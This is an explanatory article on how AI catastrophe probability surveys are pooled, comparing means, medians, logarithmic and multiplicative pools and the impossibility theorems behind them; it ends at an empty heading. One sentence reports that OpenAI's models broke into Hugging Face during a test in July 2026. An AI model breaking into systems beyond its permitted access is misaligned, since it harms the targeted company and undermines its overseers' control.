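# Pooling Expert Probabilities, and What an Averaged AI Risk Estimate Represents

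## What are the averaged AI risk figures, and how are they produced?

An averaged AI risk figure is a single percentage that a survey team calculates from many people's estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a disaster of that order. One person's estimate is informally called p(doom). Statisticians and philosophers call combining several people's probabilities into one opinion pooling, and the problem is older than AI risk. Pooling is awkward for AI risk because the experts disagree enormously and nobody can check their estimates against past cases.

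AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, collected answers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. Its general question on the worst outcomes asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported. A journalist can therefore cite the same answers to report that AI researchers put the risk at almost one in five or at one in ten.

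To produce the two figures, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five conferences or in one journal, and about a tenth replied. It randomly assigns each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question, as its *FAQ* explains for the 2023 round. Each respondent types in a number, and the team takes the mean and median of all the numbers. An average need not match any individual answer, and probably no respondent answered 18.3%.

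### Credences and odds

The number that a respondent types in is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%. A credence of 10% in catastrophe does not mean that one AI transition in ten has ended badly, since there have been no earlier ones to count. The traditional way to give such a number content is through betting: a person with a credence of 10% regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. (For human extinction the ticket has the drawback that nobody could collect on it, which is one reason to treat the bet as an illustration only.)

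A person's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. If outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, the credences in them must sum to 100%, so someone who gives 10% to catastrophe must give 90% to its absence. A broader claim must also get at least as much credence as any narrower claim that implies it. AI Impacts relies on this rule when it compares its question wordings. Someone who gives 5% to extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years should give at least 5% to the same outcome with no time limit.

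Coherence rules out very little, though. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% and a colleague who puts it at 90% can both be coherent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) shows that answers in AI Impacts' 2023 data ranged from 0% to 100%.

For some purposes percentages are a poor scale, and odds serve better. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. Take an invented panel of five experts with credences in catastrophe of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%:

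| Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

On the log-odds scale, a probability of 50% is zero, and a probability and its complement have the same size but opposite signs (90% is 2.20 and 10% is −2.20). The first two experts are less than one percentage point apart, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, nearly as much as the log-odds of 90% and 99%.

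Log-odds matter because, by Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose all five experts learn something that they agree is ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming. The expert at 0.1% moves to about 1%, the one at 1% to about 9%, and the one at 90% to about 99%. Although these changes are very different in percentage points, each expert's log-odds rise by the same 2.3.

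### Why the mean sits above the median

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted in order. Of all possible numbers, the mean has the smallest total squared distance from the answers, and the median has the smallest total absolute distance. Squaring gives far-off answers much more weight, which explains most of the gap between the two headline figures.

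In the five-expert panel, the median is 5% and the mean is 23.2%. The expert at 90% contributes 18 of those 23.2 points. If she lowered her estimate to 50%, the mean would drop to 15.2% and the median would not change. If the expert at 0.1% switched to one in a million, the mean would fall by only 0.02 points. The answers have a right skew, meaning that most are low and a long tail extends towards the high end. This is to be expected whenever most people give a low probability, because probabilities can't go below zero. With a median of 5%, an answer can be at most five points below the median but as many as 95 points above it.

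In the real survey, the high answers came from more than a few outliers. Portfolio reports 1,489 answers across the three wordings of the question, with a mean of 18.2%. Of the researchers, 51% gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least 25%. If everyone had chosen the lowest number these brackets allow (0%, 10% or 25%), the mean would have been 9%. The other half of the mean comes from how far people went above those minimums, and the top bracket has by far the most room. Suppose the people under 10% averaged 3% and the people between 10% and 25% averaged 14%. Then the top quarter must have averaged about 51%, and would account for nearly three quarters of the mean. One person among 1,489 can shift the mean by at most 0.07 percentage points, so it takes a substantial minority with high credences to raise it this much. The median would be the same however far above it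 those people's answers were.

From 2023 to 2024 the median doubled, while the mean rose by about an eighth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The 1,321 who answered the general question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 51% figure suggests that a small shift in answers may have been enough to double the median. If another two in every hundred researchers had answered below 10% in 2024, the median of the combined answers would also have been below 10%, and possibly well below if people favour round numbers. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, had already given at least a 10% chance.

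A sentence such as "51% gave at least 10%" contains two kinds of percentage, a share of people and a degree of belief, and readers easily confuse them. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. That 3% is a share of researchers, not a measure of how probable they think the catastrophe is, so it can't be compared with a median estimate of 10%. A researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more, day to day, about misinformation.

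### Other surveys and other catastrophes

In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The mean is again well above the median, though the proportional gap is smaller than among the AI authors.

The other group is an expert panel surveyed in May and June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. The institute also surveys superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions) and members of the public, and it scores their forecasts as outcomes become known. It defines a catastrophe as an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The experts' median probability of such a disaster by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

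The estimates of 10% for the AI authors, 25% for the safety leaders and between 2% and 10% for the panel are not directly comparable, because AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about different events. AI Impacts asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. Either event could happen without the other. Survivors of such a disaster could rebuild, and humanity could permanently lose control of its future without anything like 800 million deaths. Someone could therefore consistently consider either event more likely. The time limits also differ, since AI Impacts' general question has none and the panel's runs to 2100.

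The panel's figures are also conditional, since each is a probability of catastrophe if AI progress takes a certain course. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses conditional forecasts elsewhere too. Its experts expect cybercrime losses by 2031 to be roughly 52% higher if AI capabilities progress rapidly than if they progress slowly. An individual can calculate her overall probability of catastrophe by multiplying each conditional probability by the probability she gives that scenario, then adding the results. If she accepts both of the panel's medians, thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and rules out anything in between, she gets 6%. The same calculation need not give the panel's median overall probability, because the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the next. AI Impacts' respondents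 did not assume a particular course of progress, so they had to weigh fast and slow progress for themselves.

Individual statements raise the same difficulty. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary above the article changed the period to "this decade", which had about four years left, and credited the estimate to more than one researcher. Hubinger's original figure can be compared with the survey results. Extinction within ten years would count both as a tenth of humanity dying by 2100 and as the outcome in AI Impacts' question, so if his probabilities are coherent, he must give each of those more than 10% too. If the AI authors' probabilities are coherent,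 their median of 10% for the broader outcome means that their median for extinction alone is at most 10%, but they may think extinction far less likely than that, and extinction within ten years less likely still.

Even if every survey used the same definition, the choice of respondents would still make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case from an event at Harvard University, whose organizers adapted AI Impacts' general question for the audience. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 16.2% and 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes much of this difference to who chose to attend, but it also lists an added qualification in the question, the use of answer bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between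 the surveys. Because all of these changed at once, no one can tell how much each contributed. The gap between the AI authors and the safety leaders has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the two surveys were 14 months apart and people who think the danger is negligible seldom choose careers in preventing it.

All three groups answered before late July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. Insider.gr describes the following weeks as the time when fears of AI catastrophe reached the wider public. The AI Impacts results came out during those weeks, but the answers were already more than 18 months old.

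### What kind of thing is 18.3%?

One could read the figure as a credence, a degree of belief that somebody has or ought to have, such as a reader who wants to defer to the experts or the research community treated as a single believer. Whoever holds it should be prepared to act on it and to revise it by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. The figure could also be a summary of evidence. Each expert's credence reflects the relevant evidence she has seen, and the average is supposed to condense what the experts know between them. Or the figure could be a statistic about the people who answered, like their mean age. In that case it is correct as long as the arithmetic is, and any conclusion about AI needs a further argument.

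These readings diverge if a sixth expert joins the five-expert panel with a credence of 90%, having read the same papers as the fifth and drawn the same conclusion. The mean rises from 23.2% to about 34%. That is the correct average for the enlarged panel, but it looks like a mistake as a summary of evidence, since the panel has no more information than before. Someone who had adopted 23.2% as her own credence would need to ask what the sixth expert's agreement with the fifth shows. It may show that the papers are persuasive, or only that two people read them the same way.

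*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as the human researchers' median in 2024. The paper does not treat the models as independent judges. They learned from overlapping collections of text, quite possibly including news reports of AI Impacts' earlier surveys. The 10.0% accurately describes the 241 models, but it gives someone who already knew the researchers' median little reason to be more confident in that figure.

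## How can several probabilities be combined into one, and how much does the rule matter?

AI Impacts published a mean and a median, but there are many other ways to combine a list of probabilities into one. Any function that does this is called a pooling rule. For the five-expert panel, with its credences of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the best-known rules give results from about one in 835,000 to 23.2%. This difference comes entirely from the choice of rule.

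### Averages of the probabilities themselves

The simplest rule, linear pooling, is a weighted arithmetic mean. Suppose the experts' probabilities for an event are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and each expert has a weight, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1. The linear pool is then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A survey mean gives everyone the same weight, 1/n, and for the panel it is 23.2%. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) uses the example of three epidemiologists, Anya, Bon and Carys, who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 50%. If Carys gets half the weight of each colleague because her research is not directly on polio, it drops to 46%. If one expert gets all the weight, the pooled probability is the same as that expert's probability.

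When there are more than two outcomes, the same formula applies to each. If every expert's probabilities sum to 1, the pooled probabilities do too, without adjustment.

Elkin and Pettigrew trace linear pooling at least to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone. Stone considered a group that must make a joint decision and whose members agree on what they want but not on how likely things are. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, suggest the idea may be as old as Laplace.

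A trimmed mean limits the effect of outlying answers by dropping equal numbers of the highest and lowest answers and averaging the rest. Dropping one of each from the panel leaves 1%, 5% and 20%, with a mean of 8.7%. Trimming until only the middle answer is left gives the median, 5%.

For a yes-or-no event, the median probabilities of the two outcomes sum to 100%. Here the median is 5% for a catastrophe and 95% for no catastrophe. With three outcomes, the medians may not sum to 100%. Suppose three experts each give 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. Each outcome then has a median of 10%, so the medians sum to 30%, and the analyst would have to scale each up to a third. Trimmed means can have the same problem.

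### Geometric means and odds

A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. It suits numbers that differ by large factors, as the panel's do, but it doesn't work on raw probabilities. The geometric mean of the five credences in catastrophe is 3.9%. The credences in no catastrophe are 99.9%, 99%, 95%, 80% and 10%, and their geometric mean is 59.6%. The two means sum to 63.5%, but they should sum to 100% because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't.

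Whenever the experts disagree, the geometric means for an event and its complement sum to less than 100%. This is because the arithmetic means sum to exactly 100%, and a geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers unless the numbers are all equal. For the three epidemiologists, the geometric means are 43.8% and 45.8%, which sum to about 90%.

Logarithmic pooling solves the problem by rescaling. Let G be the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for the event and H the geometric mean of their probabilities for its complement. The logarithmic pool is

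G / (G + H)

For the panel, that is 3.9 divided by 63.5, or 6.1%. (To give the experts unequal weights, one raises each probability to the power of its weight before multiplying.)

For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The pooled probability is G/(G + H) for the event and H/(G + H) for its complement, so the pooled odds are G/H. This ratio of geometric means equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios, which are the experts' odds. On the log-odds scale, the rule is an ordinary average. The panel's log-odds average −2.73, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 15, or 6.1% again.

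The arithmetic mean of the odds is unsuitable because the result depends on whether the odds are expressed for or against catastrophe. The panel's odds in favour average 1.86, which implies a 65% probability of catastrophe, while their odds against average 224, which implies a probability of 0.4%. The expert who gave 90% dominates the first average, and the expert who gave 0.1% dominates the second.

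To pool probabilities logarithmically over several outcomes, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and divides it by the sum of those means. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a monster hiding under one of three beds, in which linear pooling gives Bed 3 a probability of 49.98% and logarithmic pooling gives it about 94.6%. These figures could arise if one person gave Bed 1 only 0.04% and split the rest equally between Beds 2 and 3, while another gave Bed 2 only 0.04% and split the rest equally between Beds 1 and 3. Together they have nearly ruled out Beds 1 and 2, but the linear pool still gives each of those beds about 25%. The logarithmic pool looks much more sensible here, provided that both people had good reason to be so sure. If one of them had looked under the wrong bed, 94.6% would be far too confident.

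The result of logarithmic pooling can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives 1/6 to heavy rain and 1/3 to light rain, and the other gives the reverse. If the analyst pools only "rain" and "no rain", the chance of no rain stays at 50%. If she pools all three outcomes, it rises to about 51.5%, even though both forecasters gave 50%.

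The effect can be larger for AI risk. Suppose two experts both put catastrophe at 10%. One divides this into 9% for extinction and 1% for permanent disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. Pooling catastrophe against no catastrophe with the geometric mean gives 10%. Pooling the three outcomes separately gives 3%, 3% and 90%, which rescales to a total of 6.25% for catastrophe. A survey team using this rule could therefore lower its headline figure by asking a more detailed question. The linear pool gives 10% either way.

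The history of logarithmic pooling is less well documented than that of linear pooling. According to Vansteenberghe's lecture notes, *Quantitative methods in finance* (2026), Genest and Zidek attribute the rule to Peter Hammond in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), the standard older review.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) shows that the linear and logarithmic pools belong to a larger family. Each rule in the family takes one kind of mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so they sum to one. One such rule uses the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal and gives low numbers even more influence than the geometric mean does. For the panel, it gives 1.3%. Koliander and colleagues warn that different rules can give very different results and that no single rule is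 universally accepted.

### Extremizing and multiplying

Extremizing moves a pooled probability away from 50%. The analyst multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which is the same as raising the odds to that power. A factor of 1.5 raises a pooled 80% to 89% and lowers the panel's logarithmic pool from 6.1% to 1.6%. The analyst can also extremize a linear pool, and the same factor lowers the panel's mean from 23.2% to 14.3%. For several outcomes, the analyst raises each pooled probability to the chosen power and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

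The usual reason for extremizing a pooled probability, or moving it further from 50%, is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore more cautious than someone who had all of it. The experts' answers don't determine how far to move it. The analyst usually has to estimate that from how similar forecasters did on questions with known answers, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe.

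Multiplicative pooling, which some philosophers call "upco", multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales without taking a root. For a yes-or-no event, the pooled odds are the product of the experts' odds:

1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 9 ≈ 1/835,000

Dietrich and List also include a fixed probability function in the product to represent background information that everyone shares. If this function gives every outcome the same probability, it cancels out and leaves the simple version above.

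The result looks absurd for the panel, but multiplying can be right when each expert's opinion comes from separate evidence. It is badly wrong when the experts have all read the same things. Two experts who both say 10% get a pooled probability of 1.2%, and ten get about one in 3.5 billion. If all 1,489 respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 question had answered 10%, multiplying would have given a probability with more than 1,400 zeros after the decimal point.

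Elkin and Pettigrew treat logarithmic pooling as a special case of multiplicative pooling. In both, the pooled log-odds for a yes-or-no event are a weighted sum of the experts' log-odds, and the rules differ only in what the weights add up to. In logarithmic pooling they add up to 1. Multiplicative pooling of the panel gives each of the five experts a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 5. Extremizing the logarithmic pool by 1.5 makes the weights add up to 1.5. Raising the sum from 1 to 5 takes the panel's pooled probability from 6.1% to one in 835,000, and much of the argument about these rules is about how high the sum should be.

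### Who moves the result

Suppose a sixth expert now joins the panel and puts the risk at one in a million.

| Rule | Five experts | Six experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear pool) | 23.2% | 19.4% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Median | 5% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds (logarithmic pool) | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Multiplicative pool | 1 in 835,000 | 1 in 835 billion |

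If the new expert had said 0.1% instead of one in a million, the mean would still have been 19.4%, but the geometric mean of odds would have been 3.2% instead of 1.0%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) has a simpler example with two experts, where one says 0.1% and the other says 50%. Their logarithmic pool is about 3%, while their mean is 25%.

Logarithmic pooling gives more influence to experts who are close to certain, whether they think the risk is low or high. If the sixth expert had been 99.9999% sure of catastrophe instead of safety, her estimate would have raised the geometric mean of odds from 6.1% to 51%, but the arithmetic mean only to 36%.

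Removing the original five experts one at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Expert removed | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| 1% | 28.8% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |

Removing the expert at 90% lowers the mean by almost three quarters, while removing anyone else changes it by less than six percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, the experts at 0.1% and 90% both have a large influence, but the one at 90% has slightly more because her log-odds are further from the average. The median also changes a lot when one expert is removed, mostly because the panel is small and its answers are far apart. In a survey with more than a thousand respondents, removing one person would rarely change the median.

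The choice of rule matters much less when no estimate is near 0% or 100%. The three epidemiologists' linear pool is 50%, their logarithmic pool is 49%, and even their multiplicative pool is 47%. The median is higher, at 60%, because it depends only on Bon's estimate. AI risk estimates are hard to pool because they range over several orders of magnitude, and because many are low enough for the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million to matter.

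### Zeros and floors

Under logarithmic pooling, if one expert answers exactly 0%, the product of the experts' probabilities is zero, so the pooled probability is 0% even if a thousand colleagues say 50%. If one expert answers exactly 100% and nobody says 0%, the pooled probability is 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the products for the event happening and not happening are both zero, and the pooled probability is undefined. For this reason, Dietrich and List define logarithmic and multiplicative pooling only for people who give every possibility a probability above zero.

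The answers in AI Impacts' 2023 data ran from 0% to 100%, so the logarithmic pool of the raw answers is undefined. An analyst who wants to use the rule has to drop these extreme answers or replace them, and the choice of replacement can change the result a lot. Suppose 95 of 100 respondents say 10% and the other five say 0%. The logarithmic pool is 8.1% if the analyst replaces the zeros with 0.1%, 5.9% if she uses one in a million, and 4.2% if she uses one in a billion. Dropping the zeros gives 10%. A respondent who types 0 may only mean "too small to bother with", and the analyst can't tell from the answer which of these numbers the respondent would have accepted. The mean is about 9.5% whether the analyst keeps the zeros or replaces them with any of the three small numbers.

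Critics of linear pooling make the opposite complaint, that one high answer sets a minimum for the result. The expert at 90% keeps the panel's mean at 18% or above even if the other four are certain that there will be no catastrophe, however good their evidence. Whether this is a fault depends on what the average is for. If a reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the expert at 90% is the one to believe, her own estimate should not be below 18% either.

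One person's estimate sets a minimum for an arithmetic average, and that minimum falls as the group grows because each person's weight shrinks. A single zero makes a geometric average zero, however large the group is.

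## Why can no pooling rule have every property we want?

Theorists usually compare pooling rules by writing down general requirements, called axioms, and working out which rules meet them. The results are mostly discouraging. When there are at least three possible outcomes, some combinations of reasonable requirements can be met only by a dictatorship, a rule that copies one person's probabilities and ignores everyone else's. A survey that distinguishes extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither meets the three-outcome condition.

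### Pooling one event at a time

Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. To pool opinions on extinction, an analyst should need to know only how likely each expert thinks extinction is. Dietrich and List connect this with the democratic idea that a group's view on an issue should come from its members' views on that issue. The requirement also lets the analyst work through a long list of questions one by one, and it prevents whoever draws up the list from changing the answer to one question by adding or removing another. Adding "hail" to the list, for example, doesn't change the pooled probability of snow. Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that eventwise independence is equivalent to this protection against changes in the list.

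Logarithmic pooling lacks the property, so dividing the outcomes more finely can change its results. Suppose two experts both give catastrophe a 20% probability, but one divides this into 1% for extinction and 19% for disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. Pooling over the three outcomes (extinction, disempowerment and no catastrophe) gives catastrophe a probability of 9.8%. If both experts had divided their 20% evenly, the pooled probability would have been 20%.

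The 9.8% is also odd because the experts agreed on 20%. Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish two versions of unanimity preservation. In the local version, if everyone gives an event the same probability, the pool must give it that probability too. The global version requires this only if the experts agree about every event. Logarithmic pooling satisfies the global version but not the local one.

A related requirement, zero preservation, is that if every expert gives an event zero probability, the pool must too. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that with three or more outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy eventwise independence and zero preservation.

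Take two outcomes, A and B, and suppose everyone gives B zero. Then everyone gives "A or B" the same probability as A. The pooled probability of B is zero, so the pooled probability of "A or B" must equal that of A. The rule therefore applies the same function to the experts' probabilities for "A or B" as it does to their probabilities for A. By the same argument with A at zero, it applies that function to B as well. So there is a single function, D, for all events. (A third outcome has to exist to take up the rest of everyone's probability. Otherwise, giving B zero would force everyone to give A 100%.)

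Now let x be the list of the experts' probabilities for A and y the list for B, with no zeros assumed. Since A and B exclude each other, coherence requires that

D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

The only functions that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 multiply each expert's probability by a fixed weight and add up the results. An event that is certain to happen has a pooled probability of 1, so the weights must sum to 1, which makes the function a linear pool.

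Global unanimity preservation can replace zero preservation in the theorem. Under eventwise independence, an event's pooled probability depends only on the probabilities people give that event. If everyone gives it zero, the pooled probability is therefore the same as it would be if they also agreed about everything else, and in that case global unanimity preservation makes it zero.

The theorem does not hold when there are only two outcomes, because coherence then requires only that the pooled probabilities of the event and its complement sum to 1. Both the median and the geometric mean of odds meet that condition.

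The theorem implies that an analyst can't give experts different weights on different topics. Suppose an engineer gives 30% to extinction, 10% to disempowerment and 60% to neither, while a political scientist gives 10%, 30% and 60%. If the analyst gives the engineer 90% of the weight on extinction and the political scientist 90% of the weight on disempowerment, the pooled probabilities are 28%, 28% and 60%, which sum to 116%.

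The theorem still allows every expert to influence the pooled probability. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) shows that the conditions that force linear pooling of probabilities force dictatorship when the group combines yes-or-no judgments, meaning that one expert's judgments always become the group's.

### Pooling before or after the evidence arrives

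External Bayesianity requires that pooling and then updating on shared evidence give the same result as updating and then pooling. Dietrich and List point out that without it, someone with relevant information could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose it. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective credence that the product would cause harm was above some threshold. If the order of pooling and updating matters, the board could be liable on one calculation and not on the other.

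Linear pooling fails this requirement. Suppose two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and 50%, and both learn something that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their mean is 30%, and updating it gives 63.2%. If the experts update first, they move to 30.8% and 80%, and the mean is 55.4%. Logarithmic pooling gives 25% before the evidence and 57.1% afterwards, whether the analyst pools or updates first.

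In the five-expert panel the discrepancy is much larger. If the evidence is ten times as likely given catastrophe as given no catastrophe, updating the panel's mean of 23.2% gives 75%. Updating each expert's credence first and then averaging gives only 43%. So a reader who updates an old survey's mean on recent events may get a much higher figure than a new survey of the same experts would, even if she and the experts interpret the events in the same way.

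Elkin and Pettigrew credit Albert Madansky with proving, in 1964, that only a dictatorial linear pool is externally Bayesian. For two experts, simple algebra is enough. Let their weights be w and 1 − w, let e₁ and e₂ be the probabilities they gave to the evidence before they saw it, and let q₁ and q₂ be their updated probabilities for the event. The difference between pooling first and updating first is

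w(1 − w)(e₁ − e₂)(q₁ − q₂) / (we₁ + (1 − w)e₂)

This is zero only if one expert has all the weight, the experts agreed on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the event's probability once they have the evidence.

*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the case where everyone agrees in advance on how likely the evidence is. In its example, three people are all 70% sure that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, but they disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers. After they learn that the strain is real, their average probability that the country needs the policies is 66.7%, whether they average before or after updating.

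This exception is little help with AI risk. If experts disagree about how likely catastrophe is but agree on how likely a warning sign would be with and without a catastrophe on the way, they must disagree about how likely the sign was overall, because those who thought catastrophe more likely had more reason to expect the sign.

Logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian because shared evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, and an average whose weights sum to 1 rises by that same amount. This no longer works if the weights sum to something else. With an extremizing factor of 1.5, the pool of the experts at 10% and 50% is 16.1%, which updates to 43.5%. If they update first, the extremized pool is 60.6%. (Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless count all multiplicative rules as externally Bayesian. They consider only evidence that rules some outcomes out completely and leaves the relative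 odds of the others unchanged, and for such evidence the sum of the weights makes no difference.)

Dietrich and List note that some rules whose weights vary with the experts' opinions are, like logarithmic pools, externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. Further axioms can exclude these rules, but Dietrich and List consider those axioms technical and not compelling in their own right. The case for logarithmic pooling is therefore less tidy than the case for linear pooling.

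Still, the two theorems together give an impossibility result. With three or more outcomes, only linear pools satisfy both eventwise independence and zero preservation, and the only linear pools that also satisfy external Bayesianity are dictatorships.

### Keeping unrelated events unrelated

Two events are probabilistically independent for someone if learning that one has happened wouldn't change her probability for the other. Her probability that both happen is then the product of the two separate probabilities. Independence preservation requires that two events stay independent after pooling if every individual treats them as independent.

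Suppose two experts both treat events A and B as independent. One gives each event 20%, and the other gives each 80%. Their probabilities that both events happen are 4% and 64%, so the linear pool gives 34%. But the pool gives A and B 50% each, so the probability of both would be 25% if they were independent. Learning that A has happened would raise the pooled probability of B from 50% to 68%, although neither expert sees any connection between them.

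For a linear pool of two experts, the gap between the pooled probability of both events and the product is

w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the experts' probabilities for A, and b₁ and b₂ are their probabilities for B. In the example this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 9 percentage points. The gap disappears only if one expert dictates or if the two agree about at least one of the events. Wagner proved in 1984 that, apart from degenerate rules such as dictatorships, no eventwise independent rule preserves independence.

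Logarithmic pooling keeps the events independent in this example, giving each of the four combinations of A and B 25%. But this depends on there being only four outcomes. Suppose the analyst splits the case where neither event happens into two versions. One expert gives nine tenths of that case's probability to the first version, and the other gives nine tenths to the second. The logarithmic pool now gives A and B 55.6% each, but gives both together 27.8% instead of the 30.9% that independence would require. Christian Genest and Wagner showed in 1987 that the problem affects a much wider class of rules than the eventwise independent ones. According to Dietrich and List, this class includes every linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pool that isn't dictatorial.

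### Rules that nobody can manipulate

So far the experts have reported their real credences, but they may have a reason not to if they care about the pooled figure. The expert whose credence is 20% might want the pooled figure to be 20% too. The mean is 23.2%, and she can lower it to 20% by answering 3.9%. Logarithmic pooling gives 6.1%, and she can raise it to 20% by answering 99.5%. If the analyst uses the median, which is 5%, she gains nothing by misreporting. Any answer above 5% leaves the median unchanged, and a lower answer can only move it further from 20%.

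In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) call a pooling rule non-manipulable if nobody can move the pooled probability of any proposition closer to their own by misreporting. They also require consensus preservation, which means that if everyone gives a proposition probability 1, the pooled probability must be 1 too. They prove that, except in trivial cases, only a dictatorship meets both requirements.

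*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives a theorem that a rule must treat each issue separately if it accepts every possible combination of opinions and nobody can manipulate it. For probabilities over three or more outcomes, this requirement is eventwise independence, and only linear pools satisfy both this and consensus preservation. Anyone who has some but not all of the weight in a linear pool can manipulate it, as the expert who answers 3.9% does.

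The median treats each issue separately, but the medians for several outcomes may not sum to 100%, which would make them inconsistent. The same paper proves that when issues are logically connected in certain ways, no non-manipulable rule can always give consistent results while treating all people and all issues alike. Even so, the abstract that List circulated in April 2026 says the median method, "though imperfect", performs "reasonably well" overall.

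Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, reaches a similar result using external Bayesianity. The preprint is mainly about cryptocurrency exchanges that set prices by formula, but it shows that the mathematics also applies to opinion pooling. With three or more outcomes, a continuous rule that is externally Bayesian, preserves unanimity and treats everyone alike must be a logarithmic pool. In such a pool, any participant can make the result match her own opinion exactly by exaggerating enough.

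None of these conflicts arises for a single yes-or-no question. The median of an odd number of answers depends only on the answers to that question, preserves any unanimous answer, and gives nobody a reason to misreport. It is also externally Bayesian, because shared evidence moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount and so leaves the same person in the middle. If the evidence is ten times more likely given catastrophe than without it, the panel's median rises from 5% to 34.5%, whether the update comes before or after taking the median. The conflicts arise when someone wants to combine medians for different questions.

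How much manipulation matters depends on what people stand to gain. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a group that makes a shared investment based on its pooled probabilities, so its members have a direct interest in the result. When the group uses a linear pool and its members have logarithmic utility, the probabilities they report in equilibrium match how risk-neutral bettors would divide the money in a racetrack-style market, where the winners share all the stakes.

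A respondent to an AI risk survey has much less reason to misreport, since one answer among more than a thousand barely moves the mean. Exaggeration would matter only if many people did it in the same direction. If the 26% of AI Impacts' 2024 respondents who gave at least a 25% chance had each added ten points to their true estimate, they would have raised the mean by 2.6 points without changing the median. The theorems show that respondents could have an incentive to misreport, but they are not evidence that anyone does.

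### Which requirement to give up

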